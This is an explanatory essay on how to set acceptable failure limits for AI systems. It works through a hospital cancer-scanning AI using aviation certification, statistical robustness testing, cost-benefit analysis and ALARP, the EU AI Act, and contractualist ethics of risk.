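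There have been too few rocket launches for this kind of test. When one company asked for looser limits on individual risk because past launches had hurt nobody, the FAA replied that a clean record was to be expected, because the United States had carried out no more than a few thousand launches and the limit was one in a million.

Aircraft makers calculate the one-in-a-billion failure rate rather than flying for 340,000 years to measure it. If three independent units each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if all three fail in the same hour, the probability of losing it in that hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. Engineers can measure each unit's rate of 1 in 1,000. But the multiplication is valid only if the units fail independently, and the FAA warns that they may not.

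The assumption that failures are independent can be badly wrong with AI. Human readers missed 10% of the hospital's cancers and the AI missed 8%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same 0.8%, or 8 patients. In fact they both missed the same 50, presumably because the same tumours are hard for both to see. A second copy of the same AI would miss the same cancers as the first, so adding it would not help.

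The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the AI will be used on cases like those in the test. Suppose the AI finds every cancer on ordinary scans but misses one in ten on images from an unusual scanner, and only one test image in 10,000 comes from that scanner. A test on 3,000 cancers will probably include no such images, and the AI will be certified to miss no more than 1 cancer in 1,000. If a second hospital then buys the same AI and takes 5% of its images with that scanner, the AI will miss 1 cancer in 200 there, five times the certified limit.

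After an update, a hospital is using a different system from the one that passed its test, so the measured failure rate may not apply. Ten scans of one patient are also not ten independent trials. An attacker can search for inputs that make the system fail, so a rate measured on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how often it will fail under attack. Language models can be fragile even without an attacker. Levy and Perl cite a finding that small changes in the wording of harmful requests make leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time.

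### Levy and Perl's certification scheme

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage procedure that would give AI something like an aircraft certificate. In the first stage, a public authority fixes two things: δ, the highest failure probability it will permit, and ε, the range of variation in the input that the system has to cope with, such as glare or a scratched lens. In the second, the developer tests the system against both, using statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA that need no access to its inner workings. The test goes like this:

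1. Draw a random sample of inputs from one category, such as images with a pedestrian in them, and keep those that the model classifies correctly.
2. Make many randomly altered copies of each, all within ε.
3. Run the model on every copy, and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, rescale them with a standard transformation and check again.
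5. Use the curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer will score high enough to win.
6. Average these probabilities over all the inputs, and add a margin for sampling error from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the result is no higher than δ.

The bell curve lets testers estimate the probability of failures they have never seen. If the wrong answers score 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the model fails when one of them scores above 0.5, then a failure requires a score more than six standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, the probability of that is about one in a billion. A developer could get this estimate from 1,000 altered images even if the model got all of them right.

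This is also the weakest part of the method. The highest of 1,000 scores will usually lie a little more than three standard deviations above the average, so the sample contains almost no evidence about what happens at six standard deviations. A distribution can look normal near its average and still produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution would. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method could certify an unsafe system because the sampling missed a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They also report that the scores often fail the normality check when the input is text with typing errors. The developer must then narrow ε until the scores pass, or count every possible case, which is infeasible for a large model.

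The last step causes trouble of its own. Levy and Perl's worked example is a car's emergency braking system, for which they borrow aviation's one in a billion per hour. They note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they do not give the answer. For a margin of *t* at 99% confidence, it is

n = ln(100) / 2t²

With *t* at one in a billion, *n* comes to about 2.3 billion billion images. Even with a limit of one in 1,000, it is 2.3 million, though a sharper formula would require far fewer. The units also don't match, because the test measures failures per image and the limit is per hour. The paper presents the example as a proof of concept and does not certify a real braking system.

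For the hospital, though, the test's first step matters most, because it selects only inputs that the model gets right. It would keep the 920 cancers that the AI found and discard the 80 it missed. The test then measures whether small disturbances upset those correct answers. This is useful to know, but an AI could pass and still miss any number of tumours. The hospital would do better to count misses on scans with a known diagnosis. The proposal's first stage is still sound, because an authority can set a limit in public before anyone runs a test, whichever test follows.

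### Whether fixed numbers are worth having

The main advantage of a limit is that it is set before the results are known. A hospital that has committed to a 5% miss rate cannot later decide that an AI's 8% was fine all along. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit also makes it harder for AI companies to justify whatever level of risk suits them, and gives them a reason to act on their own risk estimates. They concede that it gives companies a reason to produce low estimates too. A limit is therefore much more useful when outsiders can repeat the measurement. Koessler and colleagues think that estimates for the most capable models are still too unreliable for a number to settle any decision by itself.

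Critics complain that numerical limits give false precision, and the rocket rule set off an argument about this. FAA had written its new limit with one significant figure, so a launch with an estimated risk of 149 in a million would round down to 1 in 10,000 and pass. ACTA, a firm that had built a tool for calculating launch risk, objected that the difference between 100 and 149 in a million was "real and significant". FAA answered that nobody could estimate the risk that finely. Even for the Delta II rocket, which had failed 9 times in 227 launches, about as good a record as one gets, valid methods put the probability of failure anywhere from under 2% to over 4%.

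FAA was right about the estimates, but that did not mean it had to round in the launch companies' favour. ACTA suggested a limit of 9 in 100,000, which also has one significant figure and would have ruled out launches with a risk of 95 in a million. FAA's reason for rejecting that limit, that it implied too much precision, is not very convincing.

For AI the uncertainty will often be larger, and a limit is useful only when the gap between the system's failure rate and the limit exceeds that uncertainty. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten can still show that a system failing 1 time in 20 does not meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it cannot show which of two systems near the limit meets it. When the estimate is mostly guesswork, expressing it as a number makes it seem more reliable than it is.

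Some harms are hard to count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example of risks to fundamental rights, which researchers have struggled to express as a probability and a severity. It is easier to count how often a system wrongly rejects loan applicants from each group than to measure how people are affected by being judged by a machine that cannot explain its decisions. This is a good objection to using only numbers, but a weaker one to using them where they work. Aviation regulators already combine numerical limits with other requirements. The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rules because evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out the odds, and requires particular design features instead.

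The objection to copying limits from other industries is harder to answer. The limit of one in a billion came from the accident rate of 1960s airliners, a guess about what caused the accidents and an assumed list of 100 failure conditions. None of these has anything to do with car brakes or tumours. Behrens and Özcan point out that no other industry resembles advanced AI in all its key features. Even a single country may have more than one limit for the same kind of risk. The Dutch limit is one in a million a year for new facilities and ten times that for existing ones, according to Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations*. The FAA took its old rocket limit from the US Air Force, which then loosened its own after more than 5,000 launches, so the FAA was left with a limit the Air Force no longer used.

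A hospital that applied the one-in-a-billion limit to its scans would have to dismiss the AI and every human reader, and nobody would find any of the 1,000 cancers. The hospital would do better to copy the British regulators' method than their number. They began with the harm that was already happening, decided how much of it aircraft systems should be allowed to cause, and divided that amount up. The hospital could begin with the 100 cancers its readers miss now and set a limit of, say, 50. But it would then have to reject an AI that misses 80 and go back to readers who miss 100.

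## Weighing the cost of precautions against the harm they prevent

When a hospital sets a limit of 50 missed cancers a year for an AI that misses 80, it does so without asking what it would cost to prevent the other 30. Most economists and many judges would start with that question.

### The argument for cost-benefit analysis

Spelled out, the cost-benefit view goes like this:

1. People can measure all the relevant harms and benefits on one scale, usually money.
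2. A harm that may not happen counts for its size multiplied by its probability.
3. What matters is the total over everyone affected.
4. People should therefore take a precaution if it reduces the expected harm by more than it costs, and otherwise leave it.
5. A failure is therefore acceptable if every precaution that would prevent it costs more than it saves.

Like the argument for accepting misaligned robots, the last step assumes that the system is worth using. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) points out that the European rules for medical devices make this a separate requirement. The maker has to reduce the risks, and the device's benefits have to justify the risks that remain.

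A precaution can make a system less useful as well as more expensive. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that cars would kill far fewer people if nobody drove faster than 5 km an hour, but there would be little point in having them. Similarly, the hospital's AI would miss no cancers if it flagged every scan, but it would be no help to anyone.

### The value of a statistical life

Many people object to the first step, because some failures kill and the analyst then needs a price for a death. Economists derive one from small risks. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $142 to be rid of it. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average this would save one of them. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what each person would pay, divided by the reduction in that person's risk:

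VSL = $142 / 0.00001 = $14.2 million

The $142 is invented to fit the $14.2 million, which is the actual figure for 2025 in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department has raised the figure from $9.1 million in 2012, in line with prices and incomes.

Economists estimate such values from surveys and from people's choices, including the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The result is a price for small reductions in risk. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would probably not agree to be killed for $14.2 million, so analysts should not use the figure when death is close to certain.

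In its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive values preventing a death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, or twice that if the death would be from cancer. It values preventing a permanently incapacitating injury at £207,200 and preventing minor cuts and bruises at £300. The figures include medical costs and lost output as well as the human cost.

These prices reflect moral judgements, as the doubling for cancer suggests. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

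### Learned Hand's formula for negligence

The American judge Learned Hand put the same reasoning into algebra in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man who looked after it was ashore. Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept him on board. He wrote that the owner owed a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability that the barge would break away, and L the loss if it did. He put no numbers into the formula, but concluded that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours.

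Suppose the hospital could pay a specialist £10 to read each scan after the AI, at a total cost of £1 million a year. The specialist would find 40 of the 80 cancers that the AI misses: the 30 that ordinary readers would have found and 10 that those readers would have missed. Suppose also that the hospital values finding each of these cancers at £20,000.

The AI's 80 misses then do £1.6 million of harm a year, or £16 a scan. The specialist's second reading costs £10 a scan and would prevent only half of that harm, or £8 a scan. The right comparison is between the burden and the harm that the precaution prevents. By that comparison the hospital may do without the specialist, even though the second reading costs less than the total harm.

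Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain that common-law judges weigh how likely and how severe the harm is, what precautions cost, and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. Judges rarely calculate this, because nobody knows the exact probabilities and values. They mostly want to avoid precautions that are obviously excessive or inadequate for the risk, so a £2 difference between the cost of a precaution and the harm it prevents might not sway them.

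### ALARP and gross disproportion

British safety law has a stricter version of Hand's formula, the rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and was excused only if it could show "a gross disproportion between them". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should have.

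The case was a personal-injury claim, as SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out, and it predates the 1974 Act that now governs British workplaces. HSE nevertheless builds its guidance on it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* contrasts the test with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which one adopts a measure only if the benefits outweigh the costs. Under ALARP, one must adopt it unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits. A company can therefore rule out a precaution only if

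cost / benefit > disproportion factor

and it is up to the company to show this.

HSE has no formula for the disproportion factor and expects people to justify the factor they use in each case. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to the Sizewell inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

HSE's checklist includes an example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and hurt another 300 less badly. At HSE's prices, the explosion would do about £37 million of harm. Multiplying that by the probability and by the plant's 25 remaining years gives an expected harm of £9,283. Because the consequences are severe, HSE multiplies this figure by a "disproportion factor" of 10, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000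 to remove the risk.

For the hospital, the specialist's reading costs £25,000 for each cancer caught, which is 1.25 times the £20,000 value of catching one. Plain cost-benefit analysis therefore rejects the reading, while ALARP with a factor of 3 requires it, as it would at any cost up to £60,000 per cancer caught. A factor of 2 would also require the reading.

Most of the disagreement disappears if the hospital has valued a catch too low. HSE doubles its value for preventing a death when the death is from cancer, which gives about £2.67 million. If a catch is worth £20,000, either only about one catch in 134 prevents a death or the hospital values a life at much less than HSE did in 2003. If one catch in 100 prevented a death, each catch would be worth about £26,700 for the deaths prevented alone, and the second reading would pass even the plain test.

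But if £20,000 is right, there is a good argument against the stricter rule. A mine owner who skips a precaution keeps the money, so it seems fair to make the owner spend more than the strict value of the risk, but a public hospital has a fixed budget. If it could find cancers elsewhere at £15,000 each, the same £1 million would find 66 instead of 40, and an ALARP rule that made it pay for the specialist would leave more patients undiagnosed. HSE's reason for the bias is that it partly compensates for imprecise estimates, which is a better reason when the estimates are poor.

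The result can also depend on how the hospital groups its precautions. Suppose a third reading would cost another £1 million and catch only 10 more cancers, at £100,000 each. Its ratio is 5, so by itself it fails a test with a factor of 3. Together, the two extra readings cost £2 million and catch 50 cancers, so their ratio is 2 and they pass. HSE's guidance supports both answers. Inspectors should compare each option with the present situation and require whichever option or combination leaves the least risk, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. But they should also avoid piling up barriers, and can require a barrier only if adding it is not grossly disproportionate. The hospital should test each reading separately, because otherwise a precaution that is good value can be used to justify one that is not.

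In most cases, HSE inspectors just check whether a company follows established good practice. A company can't use cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from it unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. If two people already read every scan, as they do in British breast screening, a hospital that followed HSE's approach could not drop one of them merely because a cost-benefit analysis favoured it. HSE also wants the same standard for every company, whether or not it can afford the precaution.

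AI mostly lacks established good practice. For new technology of this sort, HSE wants companies to follow whatever good practice there is and then work out from first principles whether they should do more.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the residual risk of "high-risk" systems to be acceptable, but gives no principle for judging whether it is. These systems include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan and AI in some regulated products. Providers must reduce the risks by design "as far as technically feasible", and the remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". This is the current wording in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Providers must also test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, but the article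 does not supply the thresholds.

The European Commission's stricter first draft, in 2021, required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued against this requirement while the law was under negotiation, mainly on the evidence of experience with medical devices.

The phrase comes from the European rules for those devices, which define it as reducing risks as far as possible without making the balance of benefit and risk worse. The draft AI Act left that definition out. The Commission had objected in 2010 to a standard that treated the phrase much like ALARP, and then insisted that device makers reduce risks without any regard to cost. The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised makers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

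Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that companies still weigh costs under such a rule, which only encourages them to hide it. In practice, a company shows that it has done everything possible by following the "state of the art", which tends to mean whatever the industry currently does. They note that in January 2023 Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, to keep up with OpenAI. If the largest companies set the state of the art, commercial pressure can lower it.

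They preferred the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, which brought in reasonableness, and they suggested ALARP as a compromise. The final text took only part of this:

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Law in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce risks by design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "as far as technically feasible" |
| Remaining risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
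| Weigh precautions against the system's benefits | no | yes | no |
| Involve experts and outside stakeholders | no | when relevant | no |

The Council, which represents the member states, added a different limit that survived. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by giving users adequate information. Providers must also achieve "an appropriate balance" when implementing their measures. A lawyer could use either provision to argue that costs still count.

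Somebody will probably have to weigh precautions against the harm they prevent. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought that "as far as technically feasible" was workable only if courts read it together with the Parliament's other references to reasonableness, and most of those references are gone. Taken literally, the phrase would require the maker of the scan reader to keep lowering the cut-off for an alarm until the AI flagged every scan, since that is technically feasible. To avoid this, the maker has to weigh missed cancers against false alarms, and Article 9 doesn't specify how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more cancer.

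The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the wording of Article 9 of the AI Act, but it delayed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards meant to supply the details were late. For uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already regulated under other EU laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. A scan reader on sale by then can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

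Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they only give the EU more time. This seems right about Article 9, with one possible exception. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because another EU law protects people at least as well. If it limited Article 9 for medical devices, the scan reader would again fall under rules that explicitly mention the balance of benefit and risk.

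### Risk tolerance in the NIST framework

In the United States, NIST lets organisations decide how much risk from AI they will tolerate, on the grounds that the right level depends on the application and will change over time. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that they document this level and examine the financial and other harm a system's errors are likely to cause. It also recommends that they stop developing or using a system when the risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring.

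NIST's AI Risk Management Framework defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. This definition suits a company risking its own money, but when a hospital decides how many missed cancers to tolerate, its patients bear most of the risk. The hospital could follow the framework by setting a tolerance of 100 misses a year, without asking whether £1 million could prevent 40 of them.

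### Objections to adding everything up

People who care about fairness object mainly that a total of costs and benefits does not show who loses and who gains. An analyst can publish a breakdown next to the total, or give some people's losses extra weight, as the American product regulator did for children. But the weights have to be chosen on some basis other than the calculation itself.

Other critics say that some harms have no price. The usual reply is that people who refuse to name a price still set one through their decisions. A hospital that turns down the specialist has decided that catching a cancer is not worth £25,000, even if nobody wrote the figure down. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends explicit values partly for consistency. If one department spends £100,000 to catch a cancer while another refuses to spend £25,000, moving £1 million from the first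 to the second would mean the first catches 10 fewer cancers and the second catches 40 more.

A harm can also be easier to ignore when no one assigns it a monetary value. The US Environmental Protection Agency will stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution, as Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*. If officials still count the costs to industry in dollars, they could easily end up giving the health benefits no weight.

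This reply is convincing for injuries and deaths, because people do trade small risks to their health for money. It is less convincing for violations of rights. Suppose police arrest an innocent man because a face-recognition system confused him with someone else. A survey could find out what people would pay to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of this, but his complaint is that the police had no right to arrest him, and that would be true however low the figure was. A supporter of cost-benefit analysis can accept this and use the method only within limits that protect such rights. HSE already does something similar by not allowing a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk.

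The probabilities are often guesses too. HSE recommends sensitivity analysis, which means changing the uncertain figures to see whether the conclusion changes. The hospital may not be sure that the specialist would catch 40 cancers. Under the plain test, the reading is worth buying if it catches at least 50, and under ALARP with a factor of 3, it is required if it catches at least 17. So the hospital does not need to know the exact number. If it is confident that the true figure is between 30 and 45, the reading fails the plain test but is required under ALARP.

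This works much less well for rare disasters. If the chance of the chemical explosion could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million a year, the most the company might have to spend ranges from about £9 million down to about £900, which is too wide a range to be much use. HSE acknowledges that the greatest uncertainties usually concern unlikely events with very bad consequences. It wants cautious assumptions in such cases, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino likewise want providers to resolve uncertainty in favour of precaution. That is sensible, but the result then depends mostly on how cautious the assumptions are.

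Finally, the company that does the calculation usually has an interest in the result. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this a strong objection to letting AI providers judge what is reasonable, since providers gain by resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. A small overestimate can be enough to change the result. If the specialist really costs £7 a scan, each catch costs £17,500 and the plain test requires the reading. A hospital that doesn't want to pay could avoid the requirement by estimating £10. Under ALARP with a factor of 3, it would have to claim more than £24 a scan, which is harder to justify to anyone who knows what specialists charge.

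HSE's checklist is largely a list of ways to catch overstated costs. Inspectors look for inflated figures and "gold plating", meaning a needlessly expensive version of the precaution. They expect the company to subtract any savings, and to count lost production only if it is not just postponed. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also want regulators to guide the judgement and the people affected to take part in it. None of these checks would work if the company kept its real calculation in a separate document, as the consultants advised the device makers to do.

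## Fairness to the people who bear the risk

A cost-benefit total can be accurate and still favour an unfair option. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2004) imagines a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only person able to repair it, who will stop the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion straight afterwards. The alternative is to vent the gas, which spares the repairman but gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending him in means 0.9 expected deaths and venting means 10, so minimising expected deaths requires sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because it would be unfair to the repairman and infringe his rights. Many will disagree with him, since venting would probably kill about ten people, but few would decide the case just by comparing expected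 deaths.

### Rights against risk

Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, rejects an unqualified right not to be put at risk by others, because in a modern society people's actions constantly create risks for others. He finds such a right plausible at first glance, since it seems to follow from the right not to be harmed. But anyone who drives through a town slightly raises each resident's chance of being killed by a car, so if the residents had a strict right against that, nobody could drive. A strict right would also prevent people from reading medical scans, since human readers miss cancers too.

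The obvious solution is to set a probability below which the right no longer applies, but Hansson recounts an objection that the American philosopher Robert Nozick raised in 1974. Defenders of rights traditionally hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If they accept no minimum for the size of a harm, they have no obvious basis for setting one for its probability. A regulator can still choose a limit of one in a million, but that number comes from outside the theory of rights.

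*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* offers a different repair by separating how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. Roughly, a harm is abnormal if it would call for special explanation. It would if a well-maintained car lost its brakes and hit a pedestrian, but not if an AI that misses 8% of cancers missed another, so the patient might have a complaint that the pedestrian lacks. But missed cancers are just as normal for human readers who miss 10%, and patients can hardly have a right that nobody read their scans.

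Hansson starts from a right against risk that other considerations can override, and looks for the conditions under which they do. He tries out five rules. Each completes the sentence "Nobody may expose a person to a risk unless...":

1. a greater benefit to somebody outweighs it.
2. a greater benefit to that person outweighs it.
3. a greater benefit to her outweighs it, or she shares the same risk with others in a system that benefits her by more than the risk.
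4. it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.
5. it is part of such a system, and the system is equitable.

Rule 1 is the cost-benefit rule, and it permits people to endanger one person for another's gain. Rule 2 would prohibit nearly all driving, because a driver's journey doesn't benefit the people he passes. Rule 3 permits driving, because each driver accepts the risk from the others in return for being able to drive.

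Rule 3 covers only exchanges of the same risk. Suppose a factory near your home pollutes your air to make something you never buy but another person does, while a distant factory pollutes that person's air to make something you use. You have each accepted one risk in exchange for a different benefit, which rule 4 permits. But rule 4 would also permit a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and lives only slightly better than it would outside society. Hansson therefore adds that each person should get a fair share of the advantages.

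Rule 5 requires a justification for exposing a particular person to a risk, which is a good deal harder to give than the justification for the risk itself that the cost-benefit rule requires. But the rule is difficult to apply until somebody decides how much the "system" includes. A patient whose hospital has an AI that is bad at finding her kind of tumour still benefits from having a hospital. If the hospital counts all of medicine as the system, almost any single unfairness becomes too small to notice. It would be better to compare the AI with the readers it replaces, because the hospital can change that one thing and keep everything else. Hansson calls his proposal preliminary and says it needs more specification.

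### Risks that never turn into harm

If a hospital ran an untested version of its scan-reading AI for a week and, by luck, the AI missed nothing, most people would still think the hospital had wronged its patients. It is hard to explain how, because patients whose scans were read correctly have no obvious complaint.

In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) argues that imposing a risk can damage people's autonomy. He compares it to laying traps where someone might walk. She may never step on one, or even know about them, but they leave her fewer safe paths, and people need a range of options to run their own lives. He accepts that some risks do not have this effect, such as a trap in a remote forest for someone who spends her working life in a city.

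A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship, objects that the article uses "limits" as a metaphor, since a person at risk may have just as many choices as before. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* objects that risk as Oberdiek defines it, based on the evidence a reasonable person would use, does not harm anyone. For example, a path with no trap was safe all along, even if the evidence suggested there was one.

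This objection seems strong for the untested AI, since every patient that week got a correct reading. The wrong may instead lie in how the hospital acted, because it risked patients' health without checking how likely errors were or asking the patients. On either explanation, a week of correct readings does not show that the hospital was entitled to take the risk.

### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

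The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a theory called contractualism, under which an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two restrictions that separate contractualism from cost-benefit analysis. People may object to a rule only for personal reasons, such as what it would do to their health, and they may not add their objections together. They also cannot reasonably reject a rule for burdening them if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

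Suppose that killing Bob would spare ten million people some slight discomfort. Someone who adds up harms must conclude that, with enough people, the discomfort outweighs Bob's life. A contractualist compares Bob's objection with those of the others one at a time, so his is always stronger, however many of them there are.

Everyone in this case knows who will lose. When nobody knows, contractualists disagree about how to compare objections. *Ex ante* contractualists compare people's prospects beforehand, so an objection to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is a thousandth as strong as an objection to certain death. *Ex post* contractualists compare the results they expect. If somebody will almost certainly die, that person's objection counts in full, even though nobody can yet say who.

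Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, retells his main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of these vaccines:

| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| Leg vaccine | Every child lives, but with one paralysed leg |
| Chancy vaccine | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death |
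| Selective vaccine | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 whom doctors can already name die |

An ex post contractualist prefers the leg vaccine to either of the others, because death is worse than a paralysed leg and both of the others will leave some children dead. Frick also prefers the leg vaccine to the selective vaccine, but he prefers the chancy vaccine to the leg vaccine. Suppose that a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The leg vaccine gives one child, Ann, 8, and the chancy vaccine gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 on average. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the chancy vaccine, and the same is true for every other child. Doctors who choose it can therefore tell all the parents, including those whose children die, that they did what was best for each child given what they knew. If they chose the selective vaccine, they could not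 say this to the parents of the 1,000 named children.

If the scan reader's misses fall at random, it passes Frick's test easily. Replacing the human readers reduces every patient's chance of a missed cancer from 0.10% to 0.08%. The 30 patients whose cancers the AI misses but the human readers would have found end up worse off, but the hospital can tell each of them that, when it chose the AI, the change gave her a lower chance of a missed cancer.

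### Objections to both versions

Ex post contractualism seems to forbid too much. Endörfer uses Elizabeth Ashford's example of air travel. Parts occasionally fall off airliners, and one will eventually severely injure somebody on the ground who never flies. That injury is worse than what any passenger would lose by staying at home, so the injured person could reject a rule that allows flying. Endörfer replies that the ex post version must count only foreseeable harms, roughly those where each of *n* people faces a 1 in *n* chance. (At exactly that level, the chance that somebody gets hurt is about 63%.) This helps with tiny risks, but it makes the acceptability of a risk depend on how many people face it. A chatbot with a one in a million chance of seriously harming each user might be acceptable with a thousand users and unacceptable with a billion, although each user's risk is the same.

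The scan reader is an easier case than air travel, because the worst result is a missed cancer whichever reader the hospital uses. The 30 patients who lose a diagnosis with the AI and the 50 who would lose one without it have equally strong objections. Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to break a tie, so an ex post contractualist can accept the AI too.

Rüger's main objection to Frick's version is that it gives too much weight to ignorance. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, 25 of which are made of extra-heavy glass. You have to choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the weak box, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the 25 strong ones, the bullets will not get through, but flying debris will slightly disfigure the people inside for life. Let a disfigured life be worth 9.5 out of 10. If nobody can see who is in which box, each hostage's prospects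 are

weak box: 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62

strong boxes: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52

On Frick's view, you should therefore let the villain kill whoever is in the weak box, to spare 25 other people a fairly minor injury. But if you could see that Zeta was in it, you would have to save her. Rüger cannot see why knowing who is in the box should matter, and it is hard to disagree.

The scan reader's misses are more like the boxes than a lottery. Because the model is deterministic, once the scans exist, they determine whose tumours it will miss, although the hospital doesn't know which patients those are. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting objections only for objective chance, not for ignorance. On that view, a patient whose scan is waiting in the queue might have a full-strength objection. Rüger doubts that objective probabilities of the required kind exist.

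Frick limits how far ignorance can serve as a justification. He allows doctors to give a vaccine that is bound to fail some unknown children if a test to identify them would be very expensive. A hospital that had never sorted its AI's misses by age, sex or type of scanner could not use this excuse, because sorting recorded misses costs very little.

Ex ante contractualism can also favour one known person over many unknown ones. In another of Frick's cases, a miner called Jones will die unless his employer pays for a rescue. The same money could instead cut each of 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. No other miner has an objection as strong as Jones's, so Frick would rescue Jones. With 1,000 other miners, reducing their risk would save 20 lives on average, and Frick thinks his theory goes too far in still favouring Jones. He suggests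 also considering the total number of deaths. Rüger answers that an ex post contractualist could add the same consideration, and that a theory is not worth much if its defenders borrow from another whenever it gives the wrong answer.

Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues more broadly that many contractualist principles amount to adding up harms under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to ordinary risks. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* says the ex ante version suits only a small set of stylised cases. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that it ignores differences in people's attitudes to risk. A cautious parent might reasonably prefer a certain paralysed leg to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dead child, regardless of the calculation for Ann. Bognar, in *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods*, opposes using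 contractualism to decide on lockdowns and similar public health measures.

These objections suggest that contractualism is a poor replacement for adding up costs and benefits. They are weaker against a more modest use of it, in which the hospital checks how a change affects each group's prospects before looking at the total.

### When the extra misses fall on one group

Suppose that a tenth of the hospital's patients belong to a minority whose tumours rarely appeared in the AI's training examples:

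| | Patients | Cancers | Missed by human readers | Missed by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 900 | 90 | 60 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 80 |

The total is unchanged, but a minority patient's chance of a missed cancer doubles from 0.10% to 0.20%, while everyone else's falls from 0.10% to about 0.07%. The AI adds 1 in 1,000 to each minority patient's risk and takes 1 in 3,000 off everyone else's, so a minority patient's objection to the AI is three times as strong as anyone else's objection to keeping the human readers. On the ex ante version, a minority patient can reasonably reject the change.

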